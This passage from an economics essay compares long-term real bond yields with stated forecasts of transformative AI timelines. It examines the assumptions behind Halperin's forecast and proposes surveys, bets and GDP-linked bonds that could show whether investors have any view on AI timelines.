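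Benzell is the clearest case of someone changing his mind about the argument. He said nothing had changed his prior beliefs as much, then added that perhaps it had only changed his definitions. If so, he may have accepted the argument about explosive growth and extinction without changing his forecast for AI that takes over most jobs. Fradkin was still unconvinced, partly because he thought people were unlikely ever to be certain enough of such an outcome to act on it.

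### Comparison with stated forecasts

Bond yields contradict some forecasts made in 2026, but not all of them. Under the earlier assumptions, the ten-year real yield in early December is consistent with at most an 8% to 22% chance of transformative AI within ten years, depending on the baseline. Halperin's 10% to 15% chance of "things getting really crazy" before 2030 fits within that range, but leaves little probability for the first half of the 2030s. The side that bet on explosive growth by the end of 2033 needed about a 20% chance of winning to break even. That is near the top of the range, even though the bet covers a shorter period. Soares's view that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left is inconsistent with the market. If investors shared it, the ten-year real yield would be between 7% and 9%, not 2.91%.

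Some of the apparent disagreement between forecasters and traders comes from definitions. By autumn 2023, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 at over 95%. If investors had agreed and thought such AI would make money worthless, the yield on a bond due in 2040 would have been about 18 percentage points higher than otherwise. Long-term real yields were about 2.5%. Either traders and forecasters disagreed enormously, or many of those forecasters expected AI that would meet the question's definition of human-level without transforming the economy.

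Halperin's forecast shows how much a stated date can depend on a few assumptions. He started from METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI models can complete half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years. He then allowed for slower progress once companies can no longer keep increasing spending on computing power. On that basis, models would manage one-month tasks by about 2033 and one-year tasks by 2039. He added several more years because most work differs from the tested tasks and because users want models to succeed 99% of the time, and arrived at the late 2040s.

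Going from one-month to one-year tasks takes about 3.6 doublings, or a little over two years at the old pace. The assumed slowdown therefore accounts for nearly four of the six years between 2033 and 2039. Halperin expected the largest companies' yearly spending to reach about $1 trillion by 2030, but Wachter and Wachter estimate that five companies will pass that figure in 2027. Faster spending could bring forward both the early milestones and the slowdown. Fradkin thought the measurements understated what AI can do in practice, because they cover one model at a time, while users combine several models with other tools.

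The record since 2023 does little to show whether bond markets or people with AI timelines forecast better. Bond prices implied no explosive growth in the near future, and the American economy was still growing at about 2% a year in 2026. But most people with moderate timelines expected the same. On Cotra's smoothed timeline, there was a 92% chance that transformative AI would not arrive in the four years after January 2023. On the shortest timeline in the 2023 essay, which had an even chance of arrival by 2027, that chance was 57%. Four years without transformative AI are therefore modest evidence against the shortest timelines and almost no evidence against Cotra's.

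Bond yields also contain no forecast of what AI models will be able to do, so nobody can score them on that. Forecasting platforms are easier to judge, because a forecaster who uses all the available information should be surprised about equally often in each direction. The Metaculus date that Andrews and Farboodi used moved earlier 17 times and later 13 times, which is about what chance would produce. But the probability that forecasters gave to human-level AI before 2040 rose on average even around the disappointing releases, so they may have been too slow to expect progress, at least early in the period. Surveys of researchers about the 2040s can't be scored this way until much later, unless they also include questions about the next year or two.

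### Measurements that would separate the explanations

A survey of AI researchers could pair their forecasts with their pension and bank records. It would have to ask separately about the chances of extinction, abundance and lasting job loss, because Elena's best savings rate ranged from 2% to 33% even when the chance of transformative AI stayed at 60% and its date didn't change. Repeating the survey every year would make it much more useful. If employees whose timelines had shortened then cut their saving, while colleagues with the same pay and pension plan did not, habit and income would be unlikely to explain the difference.

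A survey of the people who buy long-term bonds for pension funds, insurers and banks could test the claim that traders have no opinion about AI timelines. It should ask them how likely 30% growth or extinction is within 10 and 30 years, and how either prospect would affect real yields. If most say they have never considered the question, low yields have a likelihood ratio close to 1. If they have considered it and answer 1%, low yields reflect a real judgement, which a forecaster can weigh against other experts' judgements. If they answer 30% but expect frightened workers to hold rates down, Maresca's account becomes much more plausible.

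Bets that pay the pessimist first would reveal more if researchers measured each person's ordinary impatience as well. Suppose someone will pay at most 6% a year above inflation for a one-year advance, but up to 16% a year for a ten-year one. If her impatience is the same over both periods, and she sees almost no risk in the first year, the implied chance that she won't have to repay, or won't care about the money, is

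1 − (1.06/1.16)^10 ≈ 59%.

The method can't show whether the borrower expects extinction or abundance, and it would understate her fear if she could borrow more cheaply from a bank. It also assumes she doesn't expect a large pay rise, which would give her another reason to borrow for longer.

New financial contracts could help too. Halperin complained to Benzell and Fradkin that he could find no long-horizon prediction market on advanced AI that used real money. He doesn't count Metaculus because its forecasters have no money at stake. The best he knew of was a market on Kalshi, a betting exchange, on whether a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030. Passing that test is a narrow definition of advanced AI.

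Chow and colleagues suggested bonds whose payments rise with GDP. Such a bond would be especially useful when compared with an inflation-protected bond of the same maturity. Extinction would make both worthless, so by Andrews and Farboodi's reasoning about price ratios, a change in the chance of extinction would not change the ratio of the bonds' prices. If investors came to expect much faster growth, the GDP-linked bond's price should rise relative to the other's. The ratio would still include a risk premium, so forecasters could not read a probability directly from it.

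Comparing the shares of AI companies with other shares would be easier, since both already trade. A reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* proposed this to filter out interest rate changes that affect all companies. The reader noted that a problem remains, because nobody knows what Nvidia would be worth to investors who expected no AI boom.
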